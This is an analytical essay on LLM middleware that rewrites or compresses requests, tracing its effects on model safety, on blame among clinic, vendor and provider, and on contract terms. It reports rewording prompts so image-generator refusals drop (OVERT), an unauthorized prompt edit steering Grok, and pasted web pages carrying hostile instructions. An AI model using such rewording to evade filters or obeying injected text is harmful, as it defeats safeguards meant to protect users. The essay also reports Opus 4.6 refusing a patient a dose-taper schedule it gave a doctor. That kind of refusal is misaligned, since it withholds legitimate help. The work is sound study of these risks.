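*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) suggests that rewriting a prompt could affect the model's answer. It contains 22 medical cases, each in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one case, the patient takes a high dose of alprazolam, has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Opus 4.6 refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it did warn against stopping suddenly. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, it gave a schedule all five times.

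All five models in the main comparison left more out of their answers to patients than to doctors. On a scale from 0 (nothing important missing) to 4 (no help at all), the average gap was 0.38 points when Opus 4.6 scored the answers and 0.22 when Gemini 3 Flash did. For eight of the cases, Gringras also had Opus check each answer against a list of things it should contain. Answers to patients scored 13.1 points lower than answers to doctors on items that a cautious model might hesitate to provide, while the difference on the other items was 1.7 points.

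Besides the asker's profession, the wording and at least one clinical detail changed in every pair, and the doctor's version implied that a professional would supervise the treatment. The scorers also disagreed about which models had the problem. The gap in Opus 4.6's answers was 0.65 when Opus scored them but 0.06 when Gemini did, and Gemini's scores showed most of the difference in Llama 4. The average gap is probably real, but the figures for individual models are unreliable.

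None of these cases involved middleware. But if rewritten requests have the same effect, a summariser that makes patients sound like doctors could get them fuller answers about risky drugs, with less of the caution meant for someone treating themselves. Comparing facts alone wouldn't detect this.

### Rewriting as a safeguard

Rewriting can also make a model safer. In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small guard model that reads each request before the main model does. It rejects clearly harmful requests and rewrites borderline ones to remove the dangerous part. In a test with 50 harmful requests, each disguised in five ways, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 40% of the time without a guard and 0.8% of the time with the largest version of the guard.

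Rewriting can't take all the credit, because the guard also rejects requests outright. WildGuard, which only classifies requests, cut the success rate to 5.6%.

The researchers also report that the two larger versions of their guard refused almost no harmless requests. But they counted a harmless request as refused only if the guard labelled it completely harmful, not if the guard rewrote it and the user got an answer to a different question. They had GPT-4o grade the quality of 200 borderline rewrites, but a quality grade doesn't show whether the user would still consider the question theirs.

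Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, tested whether prompts for image generators keep their meaning when reworded to avoid refusals. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash reword harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a crime scene in a video game. For prompts about illegal activities, refusals by the web version of DALL·E 3 fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewrites kept the original meaning. For prompts with sexual themes, refusals fell from 36.5% to 7%, and 66.2% of the rewrites kept the original meaning.

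The benefit to users is much smaller than the fall in refusals suggests. Before rewriting, 26% of the prompts about illegal activities produced an image. After rewriting, 97% did, but at most 44% could have produced the image the user wanted, so the real gain was at most 18 points instead of 71. For the sexual themes, the same calculation gives a gain of at most about 3 points. This assumes that the images DALL·E 3 made before the rewriting matched their prompts. Image prompts may be easier to distort than questions to a chatbot.

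Services that rewrite ordinary requests to get better answers face a milder version of this problem. When Shen and colleagues used their guard to polish harmless requests, answers from a small model improved, but those from the larger DeepSeek-V3 improved little or got slightly worse. They recommend not rewriting harmless requests to large models. A deployer that uses a frontier model has even less reason to risk changing a request's meaning, because the model can usually understand a clumsy question.

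### What this means for frontier models

Several of these experiments used hosted models at or near the frontier in early 2026, and they leave little doubt that rewriting can change such a model's safety behaviour. Chen's work on summaries is the strongest evidence, because restoring one deleted rule restored good behaviour, although he ran that test on an open model. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, varies so much between models that results for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 are a poor guide to their successors. Newer models might respond to gaps in a prompt with clarifying questions, or they might answer a shortened prompt even more confidently.

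None of these experiments tested the clinic case by deleting an illness from a patient's message and counting the warnings. A model can't tailor its answer to kidney disease that was deleted from the prompt, but it might add a general warning that people with kidney problems should avoid ibuprofen. If it did so nearly every time, p′ would be almost as high as p, and the deletion would rarely matter. An added instruction to answer in two sentences could then do more harm than the compressor, because the model might omit the warning to keep its answer short.

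The vendor is well placed to test this because its gateway handles both versions of the message. It could compare the model's responses to the two versions for a few hundred invented patients before offering compression to clinics, and repeat the test whenever the model, the compressor or the added instructions changed.

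## Who is responsible when several parties had a hand in the harm

"Responsible" can mean careless, obliged to pay, or obliged to explain, and a company can be responsible in one sense but not another. A vendor that could have tested its compressor on a few hundred invented patients, and didn't, looks careless. It is a separate question who should pay for the patient's hospital stay, who should explain what went wrong, or whether the clinic was careless too.

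### Four kinds of responsibility

The weakest kind of responsibility is having caused the harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a test for this that lawyers call NESS. Something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. In the clinic's case, one such set is a patient with severe kidney disease, a question about ibuprofen, a compressor that deletes the disease, a model that gives the ordinary dose without a warning, and ten days of tablets. If any one of these had been missing, the others would not have put the patient in hospital. The patient, the clinic, the vendor, the supplier and the provider therefore all helped to cause the injury. An investigator needs that full list, but it doesn't show who did wrong.

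*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the view that someone is to blame for a harm only if they were at fault and helped cause it. The patient helped cause the injury by taking the tablets, but wasn't at fault for following a clinic's advice. An accused company can defend itself with a justification, by showing that its conduct was right in the circumstances, or with an excuse, such as having had no way to know.

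A company can owe an explanation before anyone knows whether it is to blame. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the demand for an answer comes first, and blame follows only if the answer is inadequate. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) treats accountability as one party explaining its conduct to a "forum", which can question it and may impose consequences. The clinic answers to the patient and perhaps a medical regulator, while the vendor answers to the clinic. The compressor's supplier may never hear from anyone except the vendor.

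Compensation is a separate matter, because people can owe money without having done wrong, as when parents pay for a window their child broke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with legal liability and so overlook other aspects of responsibility. Paying the patient's hospital bill would not explain what happened to the message or protect the next patient from the same deletion.

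### Many hands, and sometimes the wrong ones

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) wrote about "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, describe three other barriers to accountability she identified at the time: developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it.

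All of these could come up in the clinic's case. The vendor could say that compression always loses something. The clinic could say that the AI made a mistake, although the model gave a fairly ordinary answer to the question it received. Every company could cite its terms.

Hosted AI makes the problem harder because the parties are separate companies. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see along its own supply chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms that those deal with. The clinic may know its gateway vendor but have never heard of the company behind the compressor. A customer may also depend on a large provider for its whole product, while the provider depends very little on any one customer and can easily ignore a small clinic's awkward questions.

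Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm but usually expected another team or company to deal with it. One compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, which somebody else then turns into gun barrels. Another, who built translation demos from existing components, put the final responsibility on the client who deploys the service. Widder and Nafus didn't think he was making excuses. They trace the attitude partly to modular software, which lets engineers work on one part without knowing much about the others. The compressor's engineers could sincerely feel the same way about a clinic they had never heard of.

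Later work mostly extends this diagnosis. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar division of knowledge and control among the companies behind AI agents. *No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes accountability gaps that arise because a supply chain spans several companies from efforts to shift blame. This distinction is useful because a clinic that can't find out what happened deserves more sympathy than a vendor that refuses to disclose it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that people designed these supply chains and could redesign them.

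Individuals can still be responsible when several parties contributed to a harm. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility when people act together. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects several familiar excuses. If "someone else would have done it" excused one person, it would excuse all the others too. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. He also recommends describing the outcome precisely. "A patient was injured" has at least five causes, but far fewer people helped decide whether software could delete a diagnosis from a patient's message unnoticed.

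Another worry is that nobody could have predicted what the software would do. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine can't foresee its behaviour and so can't fairly be held responsible for it, a problem he called the "responsibility gap". The worry applies to compressors such as LLMLingua-2 because they learn from examples what to delete, so no engineer decided to remove the clause about kidney disease.

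*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes "fatalists", including Matthias, who think nothing can close responsibility gaps, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reject both views in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in blame long before machine learning, and that a gap in blame differs from a gap in explanation.

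Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. This point seems decisive for the compressor. Nobody could have predicted which clause it would remove from this message, but anyone who sells software that deletes words can predict that it will sometimes delete important ones.

The opposite danger is that blame falls on whoever is nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. One of the paper's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no gauge that directly showed how much was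 left. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

A clinic administrator could easily end up in the same position. Kong's statistics, for example, show how many tokens the compressor saved but not which words it removed. The patient could become a crumple zone too if the clinic's website tells people to check any medical advice with a doctor.

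### The case against the rewriter

The argument for holding the gateway vendor responsible has three premises:

1. Anyone who alters a message on its way to someone who will act on it should answer for the effects.
2. The vendor altered the patient's message, using its supplier's compressor.
3. Only the gateway held both the original and the effective request, so only the vendor could have noticed what was missing.

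People should be accountable for altering messages. A hospital interpreter who left out a patient's kidney disease would have to explain the omission, even if the doctor had asked for a short version.

The vendor may argue that it only supplied a tool, which the clinic configured. This is a good argument for some features, such as LiteLLM's hooks, where the operator writes the code and so determines what it does. With a compressor, though, the clinic only sets the compression ratio, while the vendor's model determines the wording. Whether the clinic's choice of ratio relieves the vendor of responsibility depends on what the vendor told the clinic. If the sales material promised "negligible accuracy loss", the clinic didn't get what it agreed to. If the vendor left patients' messages uncompressed by default and warned against changing this, a clinic that changed it anyway takes on most of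 the blame.

Even the vendor might not have noticed the missing text, although its gateway held both versions of the message. Probably no employee read either version, and privacy rules may have forbidden it. An automatic comparison might also have failed, because software is poor at detecting omissions. But the vendor could have tested the compressor on sample messages, exempted whatever patients typed, or left a marker where text was missing. If the vendor is negligent, it is because it did none of these things.

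The supplier also had a part in the harm, because its software chose what to delete. Its servers held the message before and after shortening, though not the finished request. The supplier deserves some of the blame if it sold the compressor for medical use or did not disclose known weaknesses. If it did not know that a clinic was involved, the vendor bears more of the blame, because the vendor knew both its customer and its supplier.

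Responsibility is harder to assign when a change does harm only in combination with another. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, points out that each company in a chain can add instructions that the others don't know about. It asks whether a company should be accountable only for its own additions or also for how they interact with everyone else's. In Maria Lopez's case, the added instruction not to ask questions might have been harmless if the compressor hadn't also removed the mention of her kidney disease. It seems fair to expect more of whoever can see the combination. The gateway has every instruction and the compressed message, while the clinic may see only the instructions it wrote.

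### The case against the deployer

The argument for holding the clinic responsible is closer to everyday ideas about shops and hospitals:

1. Anyone who offers a service for others to rely on should take reasonable care over what goes into it.
2. The clinic chose the gateway and the model, offered the assistant to patients, and was the only party the patient dealt with.
3. With reasonable care, the clinic would have discovered that messages were losing important facts.

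The clinic can hardly dispute that it chose the assistant or that patients relied on it. Its defence is that it could not have known about the deletion. Cobbe and colleagues lend this some support, noting that customers often have to accept standard terms and can't see inside the services they buy. Discussing a draft of the EU's AI Act, they also warn that giving companies duties they can't fulfil may encourage them to pretend that they can.

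But the clinic could have tested for the problem without knowing that a compressor existed, by typing in long messages from imaginary patients with kidney disease, allergies or pregnancies and checking whether the assistant gave the right warnings. A clinic whose assistant gives out drug doses ought to do this anyway, because the model itself might get them wrong. Thompson suggests that the standard for negligence should depend partly on how much the outcome matters, and a wrong dose matters a great deal. The defence still works if the deletions were too rare for a sensible number of tests to catch, or if someone altered the gateway after the clinic had tested it.

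Even a clinic with a perfect defence owes the patient an explanation, because it is the only company that knows who the patient is and that the patient knows how to contact. If its supplier won't tell it what happened, the clinic can't give a good explanation and has a good reason to change suppliers.

Compensation is more debatable. The simplest route would be for the patient to claim from the clinic and the clinic to recover the money from the vendor, since the patient may never learn the vendor's name. But if the clinic's contract prevents it from recovering anything, a small clinic bears the loss in place of a much larger company. A review of Cobbe and colleagues' work, published on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, notes that the many-hands problem has prompted arguments for strict or enterprise liability, under which a business can owe compensation without being at fault. The patient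 would be paid sooner under such a rule, but someone would still have to decide which business should pay.

### The case against the provider

The provider is the furthest from the patient, and the argument against it relies on what it could have done:

1. A company that profits from a service and could cheaply help to prevent a kind of harm should do so, or share responsibility for the results.
2. The provider profits from requests that arrive through intermediaries.
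3. The provider could offer a cheap way to verify what its model received.

Profit is a weak reason to hold the provider responsible in this case. The provider charges by the token, so the compressor reduced what it earned from the patient's message. The provider does gain from the extra customers that gateways and routers bring, but so does its electricity supplier, and nobody would ask the supplier to explain the injury.

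The provider's main defence is that it received an ordinary-looking request, with a valid key and a routine question about ibuprofen. This works well against blame for this particular injury, but less well against the complaint that the provider designed an interface in which altered requests look ordinary. Customers can't add a check to the provider's servers themselves. And since researchers published their tests in 2026, a provider can't easily claim it had never heard of intermediaries misbehaving.

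Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, appropriate to the context, achievable and compatible with the party's other duties. The provider can't achieve a duty to make sure that nobody has altered a request, because it never sees the original. A duty to give the deployer a trustworthy record of what arrived is clear and probably achievable. That record could help prevent harm, but only if the clinic compared it with what the patient wrote. A provider that doesn't offer such a record should start doing so, but it would be a stretch to blame it for the patient's injury on that ground alone.

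The provider may also be responsible for the model's advice. If a careful pharmacist would mention kidney disease to anyone who asked about taking ibuprofen every day, the model arguably should have mentioned it too, regardless of what the compressor had deleted.

### How the verdict changes between the variants

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria divide responsibility differently across the four variants of the clinic's case.

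| Variant | Who deserves most of the blame | Who may share it |
|---|---|---|
| A: undisclosed default | The gateway vendor | The clinic, if it never tested the assistant with risky questions; the supplier, if it hid known weaknesses |
| B: the clinic's own setting | The clinic | The vendor and the supplier, if they played down the risk |
| C: rogue employee | The employee | The vendor, if one person could change the rules unchecked |
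| D: shortening by the provider | The provider | The clinic, if it never tested the assistant with risky questions |

In variant A, the vendor made the change, knew about it and controlled the setting. It can't say that the clinic configured the compressor, because the clinic didn't know there was anything to configure. The clinic's only possible fault is a lack of testing.

In variant B, the clinic loses its best defence because it switched the compressor on. Wanting to save money isn't a fault in itself, and the clinic might be able to justify its decision if it had tested the compressor carefully and found that it dropped almost no warnings. It would find it harder to justify keeping the decision from patients.

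In Variant D, the argument against the rewriter applies to the provider, which altered the message and held both versions. The provider can therefore no longer claim that it received an ordinary-looking request. The clinic's most useful test, comparing answers through the gateway with direct ones, would show no difference. The gateway vendor did nothing wrong, but it may struggle to prove this without a record of what it sent. An investigator who assumed that the middleware had removed any missing text would accuse the wrong company.

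The clinic owes the patient an explanation in every variant, whether it can give one from its own knowledge, as in variant B, or has to get one from the vendor or the provider.

### Blaming an employee

In variant C, a vendor employee deliberately broke the rules, so blaming that person isn't unfair in the way that blaming the Three Mile Island operators was. It is less clear whether the vendor's managers are also to blame. Much the same question came up in a real incident.

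In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that "an unauthorized modification was made" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and, according to xAI, violated its policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited the prompt bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to add checks, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that xAI did not disclose who made the change.

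The people involved in this case all worked for xAI, which made the model, ran the chatbot and controlled the prompt, so there was no accountability horizon between provider and deployer. In its explanation, the company still pointed to an unnamed individual. Widder and Nafus noticed that the engineers they interviewed often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently, and xAI's sentence does the same. The company may have had a decent reason for withholding the name, such as protecting the employee from harassment. But without a name, a motive or an account of how the review failed, outsiders couldn't judge whether the employee was a culprit or a scapegoat.

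If xAI's statement was accurate, the employee is to blame for the change, and the company is probably to blame for a review process that someone could bypass in the middle of the night. Engadget reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources, so managers had good reason to expect a second incident.

Thompson argues that people who have the knowledge and power to fix a flawed process can be responsible for the resulting harm if they don't fix it. He also recommends appointing someone in advance to oversee the process, so that everyone knows who is accountable when it fails. Nearly all the remedies xAI promised were changes to its process, which suggests that one employee was not the whole problem. Similarly, the vendor in variant C shares the blame if a single employee could remove the protection from patients' messages without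 a colleague's approval.

### Whether disclosure moves responsibility

Publishing Grok's prompts let outsiders read the instructions that xAI said it was using, but it did not prevent further trouble. The Decoder (2025) later reported that xAI had reversed changes to the prompt after Grok gave racist responses. Publication makes it easier to find out what a company did, but it is less clear that it makes anyone else responsible for the consequences.

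The best argument that disclosure does shift responsibility is that it lets the customer make an informed choice. If a surgeon explains a risk and the patient accepts it, the patient can't reasonably blame the surgeon when a competently performed operation goes wrong. Suppose the vendor in variant A had told the clinic that compression was on, that it could delete medical facts, and how to switch it off. If the clinic had left it on, the case would be much like variant B, and most of the blame would shift to the clinic. The vendor would still be responsible for any risk it had concealed.

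Accepting the risk of rewritten prompts is an informed choice only if the person understands the risk and has a real alternative. A clinic can often meet those conditions, but a patient seldom can. Few people read a website's terms before typing a question, and a patient who did read "we may shorten your message" wouldn't know what to do about it. Cooper and colleagues count click-through terms among the ways software companies have escaped responsibility for their products. A general notice makes the clinic a little more honest, but it doesn't make the patient responsible for the words the middleware removed.

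Showing patients the shortened message won't always catch a harmful omission. Someone who asks how much ibuprofen is safe may not know that kidney disease makes a difference, and could approve a version that leaves it out. The patient may have mentioned the disease so that someone better informed could decide whether it mattered, and the clinic can't shift that decision back to the patient by asking them to approve the message.

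Disclosure can also create responsibility. If the gateway marks where it deleted text, the request no longer looks ordinary, and a provider whose model ignored the marker would have a weaker defence. A clinic that gets a notice with every compressed message and never reads one is more to blame than a clinic that gets none. Companies may therefore prefer not to know about the changes, which is a good reason to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

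*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that commercial confidentiality is the most likely explanation when one company's knowledge of a risk never reaches users further along the chain. A vendor can reasonably keep its compressor's design secret, but the clinic needs the compressor's output, not its design, to spot a missing diagnosis. That output consists of the clinic's own patient's words, which the vendor has little claim to keep confidential. The vendor has a stronger case for keeping secret the instructions it wrote itself, because competitors could copy them.

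Disclosure can also expose safeguards, such as the instructions Anthropic can add to a suspected spammer's request. That justifies keeping the details from the spammer, but not from everyone. A provider could show them to an independent auditor, or publish how often it intervenes and how often it is wrong.

A good reason for secrecy does not make the provider less responsible for mistakes. Keeping a change secret denies everyone else the chance to correct it, so the provider should bear more responsibility when the change harms an innocent user. In variant D, the provider's silence protected nobody and gave the clinic no reason to suspect that the model had received only part of the patient's message.

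## What provider terms and vendor contracts say

Businesses usually decide by contract, before anything goes wrong, which of them will bear a loss. If the clinic has to pay its patient $2 million, it will try to recover the money under its agreements with the gateway vendor and the model provider. Under standard terms like those these companies offered in 2026, it would recover a few per cent at best, and the provider might also bill the clinic.

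### Who has a contract with whom

Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a rule lawyers call privity. The clinic has a contract with the gateway vendor, and the vendor has one with the supplier of the compressor. If the supplier promised the vendor that its software would never delete a diagnosis, neither the clinic nor the patient could usually sue over that promise, though the patient may have other claims that don't depend on a contract.

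Courts let an outsider enforce a contract when the parties meant it to benefit that outsider, and providers draft their terms to avoid this. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 rules out any third-party beneficiaries. xAI lets customers build its models into their own products, but on the basis that this creates no direct contract between xAI and those products' users.

Whether the clinic has a contract with the provider depends on whose account the request uses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are an agreement with a "Customer", whose own customers are "Users". The clinic is the Customer if it gives the gateway its own Anthropic key. If a router sends the request through its own account, the router is the Customer and the clinic has no promises from Anthropic to enforce.

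OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) allows either arrangement. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover ordinary accounts, also require the clinic to accept the terms of each model's maker and ensure that its own customers comply with them. The clinic therefore takes on duties towards the provider, but it isn't clear that the clinic also gains the rights of a direct customer.

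When Google Cloud services are sold through an authorised reseller, "Customer" in Google Cloud's *Términos Específicos del Servicio*, the Spanish version of its service terms, generally means the reseller. By contrast, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's commercial terms, so a clinic that uses Claude through Amazon appears to deal with Anthropic on much the same terms as a direct customer.

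All this assumes that the provider permits the intermediary. Anthropic forbids customers to resell its services without its approval. OpenAI forbids them to resell access to their accounts or to trade API keys, although it has authorised some resellers. Both let customers build products for other people, so the clinic's assistant is allowed, but many of the cheap relays that researchers tested probably aren't. A clinic that bought from one of those relays would have no contract with the provider and might be able to sue only an anonymous seller.

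### Whose input it is

The providers' terms make the customer responsible for whatever is sent through its account. OpenAI holds the customer "responsible for all Input". Anthropic makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account and defines inputs as whatever the customer or its users submit.

These definitions fit a rewritten request badly. The patient wrote one message, and the gateway sent a different one using the clinic's key. The provider treats the second message as the clinic's input. The clause about kidney disease never reached the provider, so it probably isn't an input under the contract.

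Providers have a reasonable case for this rule, since they can't see what happened to a request before it arrived, and the customer chose the gateway. But the rule makes the clinic responsible to the provider for wording that neither the clinic nor the patient wrote.

In variant D the rule helps the provider much less, because the complete message arrived and the provider cut it afterwards. The clinic's best argument against OpenAI would rest on OpenAI's warranty that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. If the documentation didn't mention shortening, deleting part of a message might breach that warranty. Anthropic offers its service "as is", without an equivalent warranty.

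Some terms mention changes made by third parties, but mainly to disclaim responsibility for them. OpenAI accepts no liability for problems that other companies' services cause, including "transmission errors". Compression isn't really a transmission error, but the clause also covers "other problems". OpenRouter more directly disclaims responsibility for the "disclosure, modification, or deletion" of a customer's content by outside services connected to the customer's account. If the clinic connected a compressor to its OpenRouter account, that clause would describe the accident almost exactly.

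OpenRouter's terms give the company permission to modify customers' content "for formatting purposes only", but the truncation it applies by default for some models goes well beyond formatting. The terms also let OpenRouter edit inputs without notice if it considers them objectionable, illegal or in breach of its rules. Customers waive any claim against the company "with respect to the Inputs". OpenRouter could argue that this waiver covers a complaint about a deleted sentence, while a customer could reply that they never permitted the deletion.

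Few terms or contracts plainly promise not to change requests. FreeLLM, a small project that routes requests to free services, states in its terms that it "does not modify or intercept what you send to providers". The sentence explains why users are responsible for following the providers' rules, so it may not work as a guarantee.

### Indemnities and caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a particular kind of claim, often including their legal fees. A liability cap is the most one party can recover from the other.

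The table compares five sets of terms. LiteLLM's open-source core is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use or sell the software and gives no warranty. A clinic that runs the free version itself has no gateway vendor to claim against.

| Terms | Who answers for inputs | Resale | Indemnity for the customer | Most the customer can recover | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial | Customer | With approval | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees, except under the indemnity | None in the main terms |
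| OpenAI, May 2025 | Customer | No | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Yearly copy of a security audit |
| OpenRouter, standard | Customer | No | None | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None in the main terms |
| OpenRouter, enterprise | Customer | No | Intellectual property claims, but not over a model's output | 12 months' fees; $500,000 for indemnities and breaches of confidentiality | Yearly, personal data only |
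| LiteLLM, open-source licence | Not covered | Allowed | None | Nothing | Anyone can read the code |

OpenAI has since replaced its May 2025 agreement with one that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas reports that the new agreement still limits recovery to 12 months' fees and excludes indirect losses. A version for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, keeps OpenAI's clauses on inputs and resale.

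The indemnities in the table cover claims that a service, or in some cases a model's answer, infringes someone's intellectual property, such as a copyright, so none of them would cover a claim over kidney failure.

Middleware can weaken a provider's indemnity for a model's answers. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity lapses if the customer disables or ignores relevant safety features, if anyone modifies the answer, or if the customer uses the answer with other companies' products. Read literally, the last condition would exclude almost every application that runs behind a gateway. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. Neither company lists a rewritten request as a separate ground for exclusion.

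Cloud companies attach conditions too. Google Cloud expects customers to follow responsible AI practices, and Microsoft's copyright commitment, which it extended to its OpenAI service in 2023, required customers to adopt a list of safeguards. ConductAtlas quotes an AWS clause that excludes claims arising from infringing inputs the customer provided. If a gateway pasted a copyrighted article into the clinic's prompt, AWS could argue that the clinic had provided it.

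Customers also give indemnities, which matter more in the clinic's case. Anthropic requires customers to defend it against third-party claims related to their inputs, and the liability cap doesn't apply. If the patient sued Anthropic over the ibuprofen advice, Anthropic could ask the clinic to pay its lawyers. The clinic could refuse to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of contract. These exceptions don't mention ordinary negligence, so the two sides would probably argue over whether it counts as lawbreaking.

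OpenRouter's enterprise customers must indemnify it against claims over anything they do in reliance on a model's answer. OpenRouter caps its own indemnity payments at $500,000 but does not cap the customer's.

Medical use makes the clinic's position worse. OpenAI tells customers its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition. Anthropic leaves customers to decide where a person should review the answers, and requires them to warn users that the answers may be wrong. A clinic that let its assistant give drug doses without review would struggle to blame either company under these terms.

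OpenAI's US government version of these terms drops the customer's indemnity, and its cap doesn't apply to injury or death resulting from negligence. A clinic would want both changes but has far less bargaining power than the US government. Still, the changes show that a provider can do business on such terms.

### Passing on a $2 million loss

Suppose the clinic has paid its patient $2 million and has no insurance. It pays $60,000 a year to the gateway vendor and $40,000 to the model provider. Both contracts cap liability at the previous 12 months' fees, and the provider disclaims responsibility for inputs. These figures are invented.

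In variant A, where the vendor switched compression on without telling the clinic, the most the clinic can recover is:

recovery = the smaller of the loss and the cap = the smaller of $2,000,000 and $60,000 = $60,000

That is 3% of the loss, and the clinic bears the other $1,940,000. The amounts change only slightly between variants unless the cap has an exception.

| Variant | Most the clinic can recover | What the clinic bears |
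|---|---|---|
| A: undisclosed default | $60,000 from the vendor | $1,940,000 |
| B: the clinic's own setting | Probably nothing | $2,000,000 |
| C: rogue employee | $60,000 from the vendor, or possibly the full loss if the cap excludes wilful misconduct | $1,940,000, or possibly nothing |
| D: shortening by the provider | $40,000 from the provider | $1,960,000 |

In variant C, the vendor would argue that the employee, not the company, committed the misconduct. The result could depend on a few words in an exception that the clinic may never have read. OpenAI's agreement includes this exception, but OpenRouter's enterprise terms don't.

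These are upper limits. The vendor could argue that the clinic's payment to the patient is an indirect loss, which most of these contracts exclude. The vendor might also owe only a repair or a refund. If OpenRouter's service doesn't work as documented, the company promises enterprise customers only that it will fix the problem or, if it can't within 60 days, let them cancel and get back their unused prepaid fees. A clinic that cancelled a similar contract with three months of a prepaid year left would get back $15,000.

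The clinic could also end up paying more than the original $2 million. Say the patient sues the provider as well, and the provider spends $150,000 on a successful defence. If the clinic has given an indemnity like the one Anthropic asks for, its total cost in variant A could be:

$2,000,000 − $60,000 + $150,000 = $2,090,000

Blaming the compressor's supplier wouldn't get the clinic more money. OpenRouter accepts responsibility for its subcontractors, but not for the companies that provide the models. If the clinic's vendor had made the same promise, it would be responsible for the supplier, but its liability would still be capped at $60,000. The supplier's own cap might be higher, but it is in a contract that the clinic can't enforce.

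A sensible argument for caps is that a vendor charging $60,000 a year can't take on a multimillion-dollar risk for every customer without charging much more. Caps based on fees work tolerably well when the likely loss is a day without service, but badly for medical advice, because the size of an injury doesn't depend on the price of the software. The clinic would have to pay the vendor about 33 times as much for its cap to reach $2 million.

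Compression saves very little by comparison. The compressor removed 56 tokens from Maria Lopez's message, which saved the clinic about 0.03 cents at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. The clinic would have to compress about seven billion such messages to save $2 million.

A real clinic would probably have insurance, and its insurer would face the same caps when it tried to recover from the vendor. Courts can refuse to enforce some caps, and companies usually claim theirs only as far as the law permits.

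### Whose words the model thinks it is reading

Providers' contracts attribute a request to the account that sent it. Similarly, their models are meant to weigh the text in a request according to its position.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have. Claude should treat an operator's instructions, which usually arrive in the system prompt, rather like those of a fairly trusted employer, and should treat a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. A party's role depends on its place in the conversation, and Anthropic accepts that Claude typically can't verify who it is talking to. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, the role label on each message counts as the message's source and determines which instructions take priority.

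If a gateway adds text under the "user" label, a model that follows either document will treat that text as the user's own. With Kong's sample configuration, for instance, the model would treat the instruction not to mention participants' names as coming from the user.

A gateway that edits the system prompt gains even more influence. Anthropic trusts operators more than users partly because operators have agreed to its usage policies and so accepted responsibility for how people use Claude on their platforms. If the clinic holds the Anthropic account, the gateway vendor may not have agreed to those policies, but its additions to the system prompt would still get an operator's level of trust.

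Both companies want their models to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information rather than orders. The Model Spec extends this to quoted text within a message. A gateway that looks up a web page and pastes it into the patient's message as ordinary text removes that protection. If the gateway marked the page as quoted material, the model would be more likely to ignore any hostile instructions in it.

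Deletions are harder to deal with because the missing words have no position in the prompt. The constitution tells Claude never to assume that an information channel is fully secure, so a cautious model might ask about kidney disease before telling a stranger how much ibuprofen to take. But a model that questioned the authorship of every message would be tiresome to use.

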